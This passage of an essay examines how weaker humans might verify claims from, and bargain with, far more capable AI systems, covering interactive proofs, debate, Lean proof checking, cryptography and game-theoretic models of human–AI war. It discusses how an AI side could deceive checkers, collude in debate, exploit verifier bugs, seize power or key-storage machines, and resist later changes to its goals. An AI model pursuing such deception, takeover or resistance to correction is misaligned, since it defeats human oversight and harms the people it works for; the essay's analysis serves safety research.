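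Biological people could also ask for a separate guarantee, with their own representatives and a reserve that uploads couldn't claim. They would then have to decide what happens to the reserve as more people upload. If it stayed fixed at one terawatt and 99% of the eight billion uploaded, the remaining 80 million would have 12,500 watts each, and the uploads might resent that. If it shrank in proportion to the biological population, each person would still have 125 watts, but the group would have only 10 gigawatts to defend itself or bargain with.

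## What the weaker party gains when checking is easier than finding

Checking an answer often takes far less effort than finding it, so a weaker party can sometimes confirm a stronger one's claim without being able to work it out alone. People who have one day to consider a proposal from minds a thousand times faster can't redo those minds' work, but they may be able to check it. Theorists have established which kinds of claims a weak checker can confirm. In 2026 AI systems wrote well over a hundred million lines of proof for computers to check.

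### A puzzle with 100 switches

A puzzle has a panel of 100 switches and 400 rules, such as "switch 3 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on", and the goal is to set the switches so that every rule is satisfied. Testing a proposed setting takes at most 1,200 look-ups, three for each rule, which a patient person could do in an afternoon. Finding a solution by blind search is far harder because there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion a second would need 40 trillion years to try them all.

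Each extra switch adds very little work to checking a setting but doubles the work of a blind search. On the mature conventional hardware described earlier, searching every setting of 100 switches would use a terawatt of power for nearly two months. With 200 switches, the search would take far more energy than the Sun will give off in its lifetime.

Clever search is much faster than blind search. Existing programs solve most 100-switch puzzles in under a second, because one choice often forces many others. For rules of this kind, a known method never needs more than about 1.31ⁿ steps for $n$ switches. That is less than a trillion steps for 100 switches, but about 10¹¹⁷ for 1,000.

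Computer scientists call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check fast. The switch puzzle is in NP because a working setting is the proof.

Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, even though AI settled many famous problems in 2026. Most experts think they differ. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast method for puzzles like this one would give a fast method for everything in NP. If someone found a practical method of this kind, both AI and humans could find solutions almost as easily as they could check them.

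NP guarantees short, checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. Suppose the AI side claims that no setting of the switches will make a reactor fail. A single failing setting would refute the claim, but if the claim is true, nobody knows a way to always give a short proof of it. This is a problem because a weaker party would want to check claims that nothing can go wrong.

### Questioning a prover that may be lying

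An interactive proof can fill this gap by letting a weak checker question a powerful, untrusted prover and accept false claims only with small probability. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai proposed a similar one independently.

One such procedure, the sum-check protocol, works even on a very small example. A machine has two safety switches, $x$ and $y$, and is safe if at least one is on. An AI falsely claims that all four settings are safe, when only three are. If on is 1 and off is 0, the formula

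$$g(x,y) = x + y - xy$$

equals 1 for a safe setting and 0 for an unsafe one. The AI is therefore claiming that $g$ adds up to 4 over the four settings. Both sides calculate with remainders after division by 101, so that 105 counts as 4. This lets the checker ask about values of $x$ and $y$ other than 0 and 1.

1. The checker asks for $g(x,0) + g(x,1)$ as a formula in $x$. The true formula is $x + 1$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. To support its claim of 4, the AI has to send a false formula, such as $2x + 1$.
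2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and substitutes it for $x$. The AI's formula gives 75, while the true one would give 38. The AI now has to defend 75.
3. The checker asks for $g(37,y)$ as a formula in $y$. The true formula is $37 - 36y$, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 38. The AI sends another false formula, such as $37 + y$, whose values add up to 75.
4. The checker picks another random number, say 52, and calculates $g(37,52)$ without the AI's help. The result is 84, but the AI's formula gives 89, so the checker rejects the claim.

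The lie survives only if the checker picks a number at which a true formula and a false one agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the AI has at most one chance in 101 in each of the two rounds, or about 2% altogether. Being cleverer doesn't help, because the AI must send each formula before it learns the random number.

Adding up four numbers would have been easier here, but the same method works for the panel of 100 switches. The conversation takes 100 rounds, in which the checker reads about 1,300 numbers. If both sides use a prime number near 10³⁸ instead of 101, a false count gets through less than once in 10³⁵ attempts. To show that no setting makes the reactor fail, the AI would have to prove that the number of failing settings is zero.

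### How far questioning can go

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this kind of questioning works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Researchers write the result as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. A poor Hex player could therefore confirm which side can force a win from a position on an enormous board, without learning to play well.

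A checker can confirm even more if it can question two provers separately, as detectives do with suspects. The provers may agree on a story beforehand, but neither knows what the checker is asking the other.

| What the checker can use | Class of claims it can confirm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A short written proof | NP | This setting solves the puzzle |
| Questions to one prover | PSPACE | The first player can force a win from this Hex position |
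| Questions to two separated provers | NEXP | A puzzle with 2¹⁰⁰ switches, which a short program describes, has a solution |
| Questions to two separated provers that share entangled quantum particles | RE | This program will eventually stop |

Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved the result for two ordinary provers around 1990, and a team of five proved the quantum version in 2020. Distance could keep two AI provers from communicating. If they were 300,000 kilometres apart, a signal between them would take a second, and checkers beside each one could require answers in less time than that.

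These theorems put no limit on the prover's computing power. A real AI can prove only what it can work out, so it may be unable to prove a true claim about 200 switches, even though a human could easily check a proof. Later protocols require an honest prover to do only a little more work than the original computation took. Companies already sell related systems for blockchains. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes such systems, in which verifiers use a small proof to check a large computation quickly.

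### Debate

Sum-check works only on questions that people can turn into arithmetic, which rules out most political and practical questions. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a looser procedure in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge picks the winner.

Suppose two debaters disagree about the total of a million payments. One gives a subtotal for each half of the list, and the other points to the half it thinks is wrong. They repeat this with the disputed half, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single payment, which the judge can look up. In theory, if both debaters argue as well as possible, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE this way.

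Irving and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits. A weak program that saw six random pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters chose the pixels to support their rival answers, it was right 88.9% of the time.

The method can fail if the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the faulty step. In the payments example, the opponent could always tell which half contained the error. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described arguments in which even very capable debaters can't find the error. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proved in 2023 that, for some kinds of question, an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computing against an opponent that uses exponentially more. Their 2025 protocol handles more of these hidden errors. One AI breaks up the argument, and the other estimates the probability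 that each part is true. An honest debater can then win with about as much computing as its opponent, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.

The proofs also assume that the judge gets the small questions right, and AI systems are already better than experts at persuading people. Experiments so far suggest that this kind of oversight gets less reliable as the gap between judge and debaters widens. Debate needs at least one debater that has an incentive to expose the other's lies. If both belong to an AI side that benefits from misleading humans, they can lose to each other on purpose. In the sum-check protocol, a liar has nobody to collude with because the checker does the last calculation.

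### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can check work they didn't do more directly. They can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called a kernel then checks that every step follows from the rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this eases a "trust bottleneck" that exists because no researcher can personally verify every result. The kernel applies the same rules to a proof from a stranger or a hostile AI as to one from a colleague.

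OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows how much difference easy checking can make. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), an internal model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts reported progress on 372 of them. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out.

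Machines can also check proofs that no human could read. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 129 pages long and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a complete Lean version of 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days. In November 2026, an AI-written Lean proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

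The same approach works for software. Proving the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks and produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 1.5 million lines per library. A proof checker can verify them without anyone reading them.

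The guarantee is narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 test programs built from these libraries. Each program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system, and the libraries could still have other bugs.

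### Someone has to ask the right question

A kernel checks that a proof matches a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement is the one people care about. Xena gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem is about positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove that version, but a bad definition can also make a statement true but useless.

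Some of OpenAI's Lean code proves less than a reader might assume. For about 38 of the 290 results with code, the code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never said that the code did more.

Even reading the statement of a theorem can be a large job. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena reports not having met anyone who claims to have checked the most intricate of them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence is good when the author is trying to be correct, but much weaker if a hostile author chose the definitions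 to make a harmless-looking theorem provable.

The written version of a proof can also differ from the one the kernel checked. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. It shows that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, so checking the code gives no assurance about the paper's reasoning. It also proves that no program can correctly resolve the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language in every case. People would therefore have to rely on the formal statement itself rather than an AI's summary of it.

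The problem gets worse outside mathematics because people leave so many rules unstated. The rule that a program must not crash is easy to write formally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses errors that break implicit rules about how software should work and that automated tools rarely detect. For example, a payment program that sends money to the wrong account may never crash. An agreement between humans and AI systems would depend on many more unstated rules. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* also warns that even a correct formal model can be very hard to prove anything about, so it may be of little use.

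### Checking the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both the official kernel and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. The Lean team published a fix for the kernel within an hour of a report that isolated its bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed theirs the week before.

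The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a main kernel had missed, and he compared using one to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Independent checkers therefore help, though a capable enough attacker can look for a bug in each.

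A better solution is to prove that the checker is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he and Claude built such a checker, con-leche, which mathematicians then used to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He hasn't yet seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. That is reassuring about present systems, but a weaker party would have to assume that its rival would try to exploit such bugs.

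Con-leche's soundness proof doesn't cover the software that runs it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) therefore recommends also running a version written in another programming language, which is unlikely to share the same hidden fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) documents such a fault, a memory error that testing revealed in the Lean software underneath a verified compression program. The Ethereum Foundation lists the assumptions one verified proof system still depends on, including that the Lean kernel is correct and that the processor's specification was translated accurately.

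Any computer check of a proof ultimately depends on the hardware. If AI systems designed and built every processor, those processors could be made to pass a false proof. Humans could compare results from rival makers' machines, but few machines can handle large proofs. Xena describes needing one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to check the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and de Moura writes that the present method of outside checking doesn't scale to the largest collections. Interactive proofs take much less computing power to check. For the 100-switch puzzle, a person could choose the random numbers with dice and do the checker's arithmetic on a home computer from the 1980s, which no AI could have tampered with.

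### When a plan has no short proof

A proof shows only what follows from its premises. An engineer can prove that a bridge will carry a load if its steel has a certain strength, but somebody still has to test the steel. Similarly, no proof can establish that a rival has no hidden weapons, because someone has to observe that. The effects of a new law over fifty years depend on what millions of people and AI systems will do, so there is very unlikely to be a short proof that it will turn out well.

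People then have to use their own judgement or rely on somebody else's. They could ask an AI for its opinion, but that wouldn't replace a formal check by a kernel, which applies the same rules to every proof, whoever wrote it. The opinion's reliability depends on the AI's judgement and honesty, and the weaker party may be unable to assess either.

Asking an adviser again doesn't solve the problem either, because one with a mistaken idea of what makes a good law will probably make the same mistake every time. Repetition helps in the sum-check protocol because each run uses new random numbers. Repeating the small example five times cuts the liar's chance of going undetected from 2% to about three in a billion.

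### Codes that a stronger party can't break

Cryptography gives the weaker party another advantage of this kind. Someone who has the key can unlock a message almost instantly, while an attacker without it may have to try every possible key. A key of $k$ bits has $2^k$ possible values, so an attacker that tests $R$ keys a second needs up to

$$\frac{2^k}{R}$$

seconds. A computer with the mass of the Earth, working at Bremermann's limit, could test about 8 × 10⁷⁴ keys a second if each test took one operation. It would get through every 256-bit key in under two and a half minutes, but would need about 10⁷² years for a 512-bit key.

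Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work and adds very little to the defender's. An attacker that computed with the mass of the Milky Way instead of the mass of the Earth would have about 3 × 10¹⁷ times as much computing power, but the defender could cancel that gain by adding 59 bits. In the contests described earlier, a side so far behind in resources would have almost no chance.

Keys of 256 bits are already safe from brute force by any realistic machine. A conventional computer at room temperature that erased just one bit for each key it tried would need the Sun's entire output for about 3 × 10²² years to try them all. Quantum computers could search a set of $2^k$ keys in about $2^{k/2}$ steps, but doubling the key's length restores the original protection. Older systems such as RSA are more vulnerable because quantum computers could break them with a method much faster than brute force,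 and standards bodies have begun to replace them.

Shortcuts are the main danger because they make the length of the key matter much less. Nobody has proved that any practical cipher with a short, reusable key has no shortcuts, and such a proof would also show that P and NP differ. The one-time pad is provably unbreakable, but it needs a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused.

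AI has started to find weaknesses in cryptography. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on 1 August that Anthropic had discovered some a few days earlier with Claude Mythos Preview, using prompts that asked for hard findings and told the model to ignore easy ones. Anthropic spent $100,000 on the model's output, which a government or large company could easily afford, so the cost of such a search would protect nobody. At technological maturity, somebody would know almost every possible shortcut for breaking ciphers. Humans could then choose ciphers that had survived the search, but only if they shared that knowledge, since an AI side that kept one shortcut to itself could read everything.

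If the ciphers hold, the weaker party can hide its plans. In the Colonel Blotto game, the smaller force wins fronts only while the larger one can't see where the smaller force's troops are going. Digital signatures also let people prove who made a promise, so a stronger party can't forge the record or deny what it promised.

### Binding an exchange without force

Cryptography can enforce some trades. In 2016 the programmer Gregory Maxwell bought the solution to a large sudoku from another programmer, Sean Bowe, without either having to trust the other. Bowe encrypted the solution and gave Maxwell a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted file held a correct one. Such a proof shows that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Maxwell then offered a Bitcoin payment that Bowe could collect only by publishing the decryption key, which would give Maxwell the solution.

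Humans could buy answers from a far more capable AI in the same way and pay only for those that passed the check, so the AI would gain nothing by submitting false ones. This trade works because both the solution and the payment are digital. No protocol can make a party deliver a shipload of steel, though a contract can withhold payment until trusted sensors detect its arrival.

The payment system must also stay out of the stronger party's control. Bitcoin is secure only while no single party has most of the computing power on its network, because a party with a majority could rewrite recent payments. An AI side with 99% of the world's computing power could do that easily. It could also seize the machines that store people's keys, and longer keys would not prevent this.

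The stronger side can also refuse to be questioned. If humans insist on a proof before they approve a new power station or a change in the law, it would be hard to get a false claim past them. But this restrains the AI side only if it needs their approval. If it builds the power station anyway, humans can't shut the station down just by proving that the AI side broke the rules.

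## What each outcome does to the stability of agreements

An agreement between humans and AI systems could become worthless if the stronger side stopped keeping it, even if they had checked every claim in it. How much each side gains by keeping the agreement depends on how large the capability gap is and whether it is changing. Some philosophers doubt that very unequal parties can owe each other justice.

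### Whether justice needs rough equality

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others, so everyone has reason to accept common rules. But he wrote that God's right to rule comes from irresistible power and needs no agreement.

David Hume imagined a version of this with humans as the stronger party in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He described rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to make us feel their resentment. Hume thought humanity would require us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could have no property of their own. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to think they were in this position and to drop all restraint. So people may drop restraint long before the gap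 is that wide.

John Rawls built on Hume in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His "circumstances of justice" are the conditions that make cooperation both possible and necessary: people want different things, there isn't enough for everyone to have all they want, and their powers are similar enough that nobody can dominate the rest. Technological maturity would probably leave the first two in place, since energy stays limited however rich everyone becomes, but it could easily remove the rough equality of power.

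In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier derived morality from the constraints that self-interested people would accept in return for the benefits of cooperation. This morality does not cover anyone who has nothing to offer, and Gauthier accepted that it excludes animals and some severely disabled people.

In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objects that this approach leaves out disabled people, the citizens of poor countries and animals, who are among those most in need of justice. She starts from what a life with dignity requires and argues that people cooperate for many reasons besides their own advantage, including a love of justice. Rawls also rejected terms based on strength. He imagined people choosing principles without knowing how strong they would be, and he denied that dividing things according to each side's power to threaten counts as justice.

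Nussbaum's reply seems right about what a stronger side ought to do, but it protects the weaker side only if the stronger one cares. Rawls distinguished an agreement that people keep because they think it fair from a *modus vivendi*, which resembles a treaty between two hostile states. Each state keeps the treaty while the balance of power makes that worthwhile, and would break it if conditions changed.

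Humans would also not necessarily be as weak as Hume's creatures, which can't resist at all. With loyal machines and allies, humans might resist strongly even if every human mind were far behind AI. Hobbes's point about joining with others applies to parties rather than single minds.

### How a deal that suits both sides can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions two rational sides have some peaceful deal that both prefer to fighting, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. They may still fight if each hides its real strength, or if they can't trust each other to keep the deal later. A changing capability gap creates the second problem, which is called a commitment problem.

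Suppose two sides, A and B, divide a pie worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. If they go to war, each side loses 0.1 and the winner takes whatever pies are left. A has an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 40% chance next year.

If A fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.5. If it waits, the most B can give it this year is the whole pie, worth 1. Next year A could expect only 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3, from fighting, so B will offer 0.3 and A will have to accept. Waiting gives A at most 1.3, so it fights now.

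The war leaves both sides worse off than a peaceful split would. If A took 0.8 of the pie each year and B took 0.2, A would end up with 1.6 over the two years and B with 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 B can expect from the war. But next year B could cut A's share to 0.3 and keep 0.7, so A has no reason to believe a promise of 0.8. The promise would be credible only if B would lose more than the 0.5 it would gain by breaking it.

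| A's chance of winning next year | Most A can get by waiting | What A expects from fighting now | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 70% | 1.6 | 1.5 | Peace |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | Could go either way |
| 40% | 1.3 | 1.5 | War |

The result also depends on who makes the later offer. If A made it, A would leave B the 0.5 that B could expect from fighting and keep 0.5 for itself, even with a 40% chance of winning. Waiting would then be worth 1.5 to A, the same as war.

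Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, but it made Germany more willing to risk one.

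A longer future makes the problem worse. If the two sides were dividing eleven yearly pies, a fall from 80% to 70% after the first year would be enough for war, since A could expect 8.7 from fighting and at most 7.9 from waiting. In Fearon's version the pies never run out. Let $p_1$ be the rising side's chance of winning now and $p_2$ its chance from next year on. Let $c$ be what war costs the declining side, and let $\delta$ be the value it puts on next year's pie relative to this year's. It attacks if

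$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

For a patient side, $\delta$ is close to 1 and the right-hand side is tiny. If war does little damage, the declining side is then tempted to attack when its rival's chance of winning grows faster than the declining side discounts the future.

This assumes that war does only temporary damage. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead assumes that war destroys a fraction of all future benefits, and finds that war breaks out when power shifts by more than the amount that peace would save. If war would permanently destroy a fifth of these benefits, two very patient sides can stay at peace unless the chance of winning shifts by more than 25 percentage points, at least if the declining side makes the offers. The prospect of lasting damage therefore keeps the peace much better than the prospect of temporary damage. At technological maturity, machines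 might rebuild almost anything within months, which would remove some of this protection.

### When the gap is frozen

A frozen gap keeps the balance of power from shifting. If A's chance of winning stayed at 80%, any terms it accepted this year would suit it equally well next year, and B would have no new strength to exploit.

The terms of an agreement may still be terrible for the weaker side. If it has a 5% chance of winning a prize worth 1 and would lose 0.1 by going to war, the expected value of fighting is -0.05. The stronger side can therefore offer it nothing, and that arrangement could last a very long time. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies the theory of war only to conflicts between humans and AI systems of roughly human power. He compares a much larger gap to people stepping on ant-hills, where the losses from conflict are too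 small for bargaining to matter. When the gap is that large, the weaker side depends on what the stronger side wants or needs.

Humans could try to make war more damaging to the AI side. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) suggests a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AI systems attacked. Humans can live without those chips, so carrying out the threat would harm them much less than it would harm the AI systems. The threat would be weaker at maturity, when the AI side could probably replace the factories quickly and would have stockpiles in places humans couldn't reach.

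The expense of a long standoff can itself lead to war. In a 1953 letter quoted by Powell, President Eisenhower worried that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or dictatorship. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient sides prefers war if fighting would destroy a smaller share of resources than the two sides together spend on arms each year. For example, at least one would prefer war if they spent 15% and a war would destroy 10%. A frozen gap is therefore safest when defence is cheap.

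### When the gap widens

If the AI side keeps gaining resources, every bargain will become outdated. Terms that reflect a human majority will seem generous towards humans when they hold half of all resources, and absurdly so when they hold a hundredth.

Humans are tempted to break the agreement first because their relative power is declining. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of resources, their holdings grow one percentage point a year faster than human holdings, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of resources. The AI side's chance then grows at a relative rate of about 1% a year at first. By Fearon's rule, humans who discounted the future by 3% a year would keep the agreement, while humans who discounted it by 0.5% a year would be tempted to attack if war would do little enough damage. If AI holdings grew 20 percentage points a year faster than human holdings, almost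 anyone would be tempted. The temptation is strongest at the start, because the AI side's share grows fastest in relative terms when it is small, and that is also when humans are most likely to win.

Goldstein points out that the rising side can foresee this and strike first. He also expects AI capabilities to rise in sudden jumps, which are harder to bargain over than steady growth. At maturity, few discoveries would be left to cause such jumps, so shares would probably change more slowly and predictably. The most dangerous period for a widening gap may therefore come before maturity.

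Some concessions make the next one harder to refuse. Before the Winter War of 1939, Stalin demanded a few small islands from Finland, and the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. In Goldstein's two AI examples, humans who let AI systems improve themselves make the systems stronger in every later negotiation, and systems that accept an off-switch become weaker in every later one. Energy and land would work the same way at maturity, because the sides would be dividing the same resources they would fight with.

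The rising side can make itself less threatening. Fearon notes that European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. An AI side could give humans part of each year's growth. Goldstein proposes that humans cap increases in AI capabilities. At maturity, the cap would have to apply to resources instead and take effect while humans could still enforce it.

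Later the AI side becomes the one with a reason to break the agreement. By then humans could win very little by fighting, less than the tenth of all energy that an agreement might give them.

### When the gap closes

If the gap closes, the roles reverse. Humans catch up through enhancement, uploading or better tools, which gives the AI side reason to act while it is still ahead.

Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, holds that war is most likely when a rising power approaches the strength of the dominant one and dislikes the existing order. Britain let the United States overtake it without a war. The two countries traded heavily, and neither made many demands that the other found intolerable. Humans who were content with their share would give the AI side less to fear, but they would have to convince it that they would stay content after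 catching up.

How suddenly humans caught up would also matter. Better education and gene editing take decades, which leaves time to adjust the terms of an agreement. Uploading could be much more abrupt, since a single upload could be copied thousands of times within a day.

The AI side would care mainly about the gap between the parties. If each side's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the electrical power, the rewritten uploads in the earlier example, with 1 gigawatt against 99, would have only about a 1% chance. A very patient AI side might want to remove even that chance, but it would have much more reason to act if humans were also gaining hardware.

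Parity could be very stable once reached, because neither side would be declining and each could do the other serious damage. Salib and Goldstein compare this to relations between superpowers, for whom war may become too destructive to consider. Parity would be less stable if striking first gave a large advantage. In Powell's model, if war destroys a fifth of everything and attacking first raises a side's chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%, every division of resources leaves at least one side with a reason to attack. Weapons that are easy to destroy in a surprise attack would therefore be dangerous even between equals.

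### Trade between unequal sides

A stronger side has less reason to attack if it gains more from trade. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

Trade can continue even if one side is better at everything. Salib and Goldstein imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do it, because half an hour of her time is worth $500. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so it could use all its chips for something more valuable.

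This stops working if humans use up a resource that AI systems are short of. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve, but they hope that powerful AI systems would end such a shortage, for instance by inventing fusion reactors. That hope is reasonable for the next few decades but not for technological maturity, when no invention remains to relieve the shortage. On the earlier estimates, the 100 watts that keep one human body alive could run 33 efficient minds. To justify that energy, the human's work would have to be worth more than theirs, and it is hard to see what that work would be unless AI systems valued things made by humans.

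The two sides could also trade resources. Humans might sell desert land for medicines, and both would gain. But this kind of trade ends once each side holds the things it values most.

### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes conflict more likely because it lets an AI's owner delete or retrain it at will. They model the result as a game in which each side gets 1,000 if both attack and 3,000 if neither does. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

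Humans could promise not to delete AI systems, but keeping the promise would hurt humans about as much as it helped the systems, so the systems would expect humans to withdraw it. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose that AI systems should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm. These rights would allow many small deals that courts could enforce. If each deal gives each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 deals each has gained more than the 5,000 it could get from a surprise attack.

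Discounting the future can defeat the argument completely, though they say it would only increase the number of deals needed. If each deal counts 1% less than the one before, an endless series of them is worth only 300. With a discount of 1% a year, the two sides would have to make at least 17 such deals a year for trade to be worth more than attacking. Two large economies could easily manage that, but only if the stronger side still wanted what the weaker one was selling.

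Even then, each side has to expect the other to cooperate. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Salib and Goldstein think that granting rights would also help here by signaling that humans meant to trade.

Owning property would also give AI systems something to lose, so courts could fine them. Salib and Goldstein would forbid them to buy weapons or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to disclose how they use their computing power. The main risk is that AI systems would save what they earned and could grow richer faster than humans, in which case the rights that kept the peace at first would widen the gap. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could delay a conflict until humans had no chance of winning, but they think rights would do more good than harm.

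Salib and Goldstein write mainly about humans granting rights to AI systems that are not yet overwhelmingly strong. They conclude that an AI with almost unlimited power would have no reason to cooperate. At technological maturity, humans might be the ones asking for rights, possibly in courts that AI systems run.

### Rival AI systems and goals fixed in advance

AI systems with different goals might restrain one another. A system that let the strongest one rob humans might be robbed next, so it would have a reason to defend everyone's property. This reason is strongest before maturity, while each system can expect a more capable one to replace it. After maturity, the leading systems could be fairly sure of keeping their lead.

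Rival AI systems could also agree to divide the human share between them. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could make credible commitments that humans can't. If they could bind themselves to each other but not to humans, their rivalry would protect humans much less. A single dominant power could instead keep order among everyone else. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider empowering one actor in this way if the alternative were a catastrophic failure to cooperate. Like Hume's creatures, the dominant power's subjects would still need some protection from it.

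The remaining possibility is to build AI systems that want to keep the agreement. Salib and Goldstein mention a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues to train AI systems to obey the law for its own sake. In the example of the two pies, B would gain 0.5 by breaking its promise. If B valued keeping the promise more than that gain, A could accept 0.8 a year and neither side would fight. This would work however wide the capability gap became, even if humans had nothing to sell.

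But developers would have to get the goals right before humans lost the power to correct them, and the systems would have to pass those goals on to their successors. Humans would also need evidence that the systems actually had those goals, and formal checking can supply only part of that evidence. A system that resisted every later change to its goals would also preserve any mistakes in them, including any mistake about who counts as human.

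### The three outcomes compared

| Outcome | Who is tempted to break the agreement | When | What could restrain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap freezes | The stronger side, probably AI | At any time, if the weaker side can't make war costly | Its own goals, rival AI systems, or something it still needs from the weaker side |
| The gap widens | Humans at first, then the AI side | Humans while they can still win, and the AI side once the old terms give humans more than they could win by fighting | At first, slow growth, limits on AI holdings and the lasting damage of war; later, goals fixed in advance |
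| The gap closes | The AI side | Before humans catch up, especially if uploading is about to make them much stronger | Gradual catch-up, human gains that the AI side shares in, and after parity, each side's fear of war |
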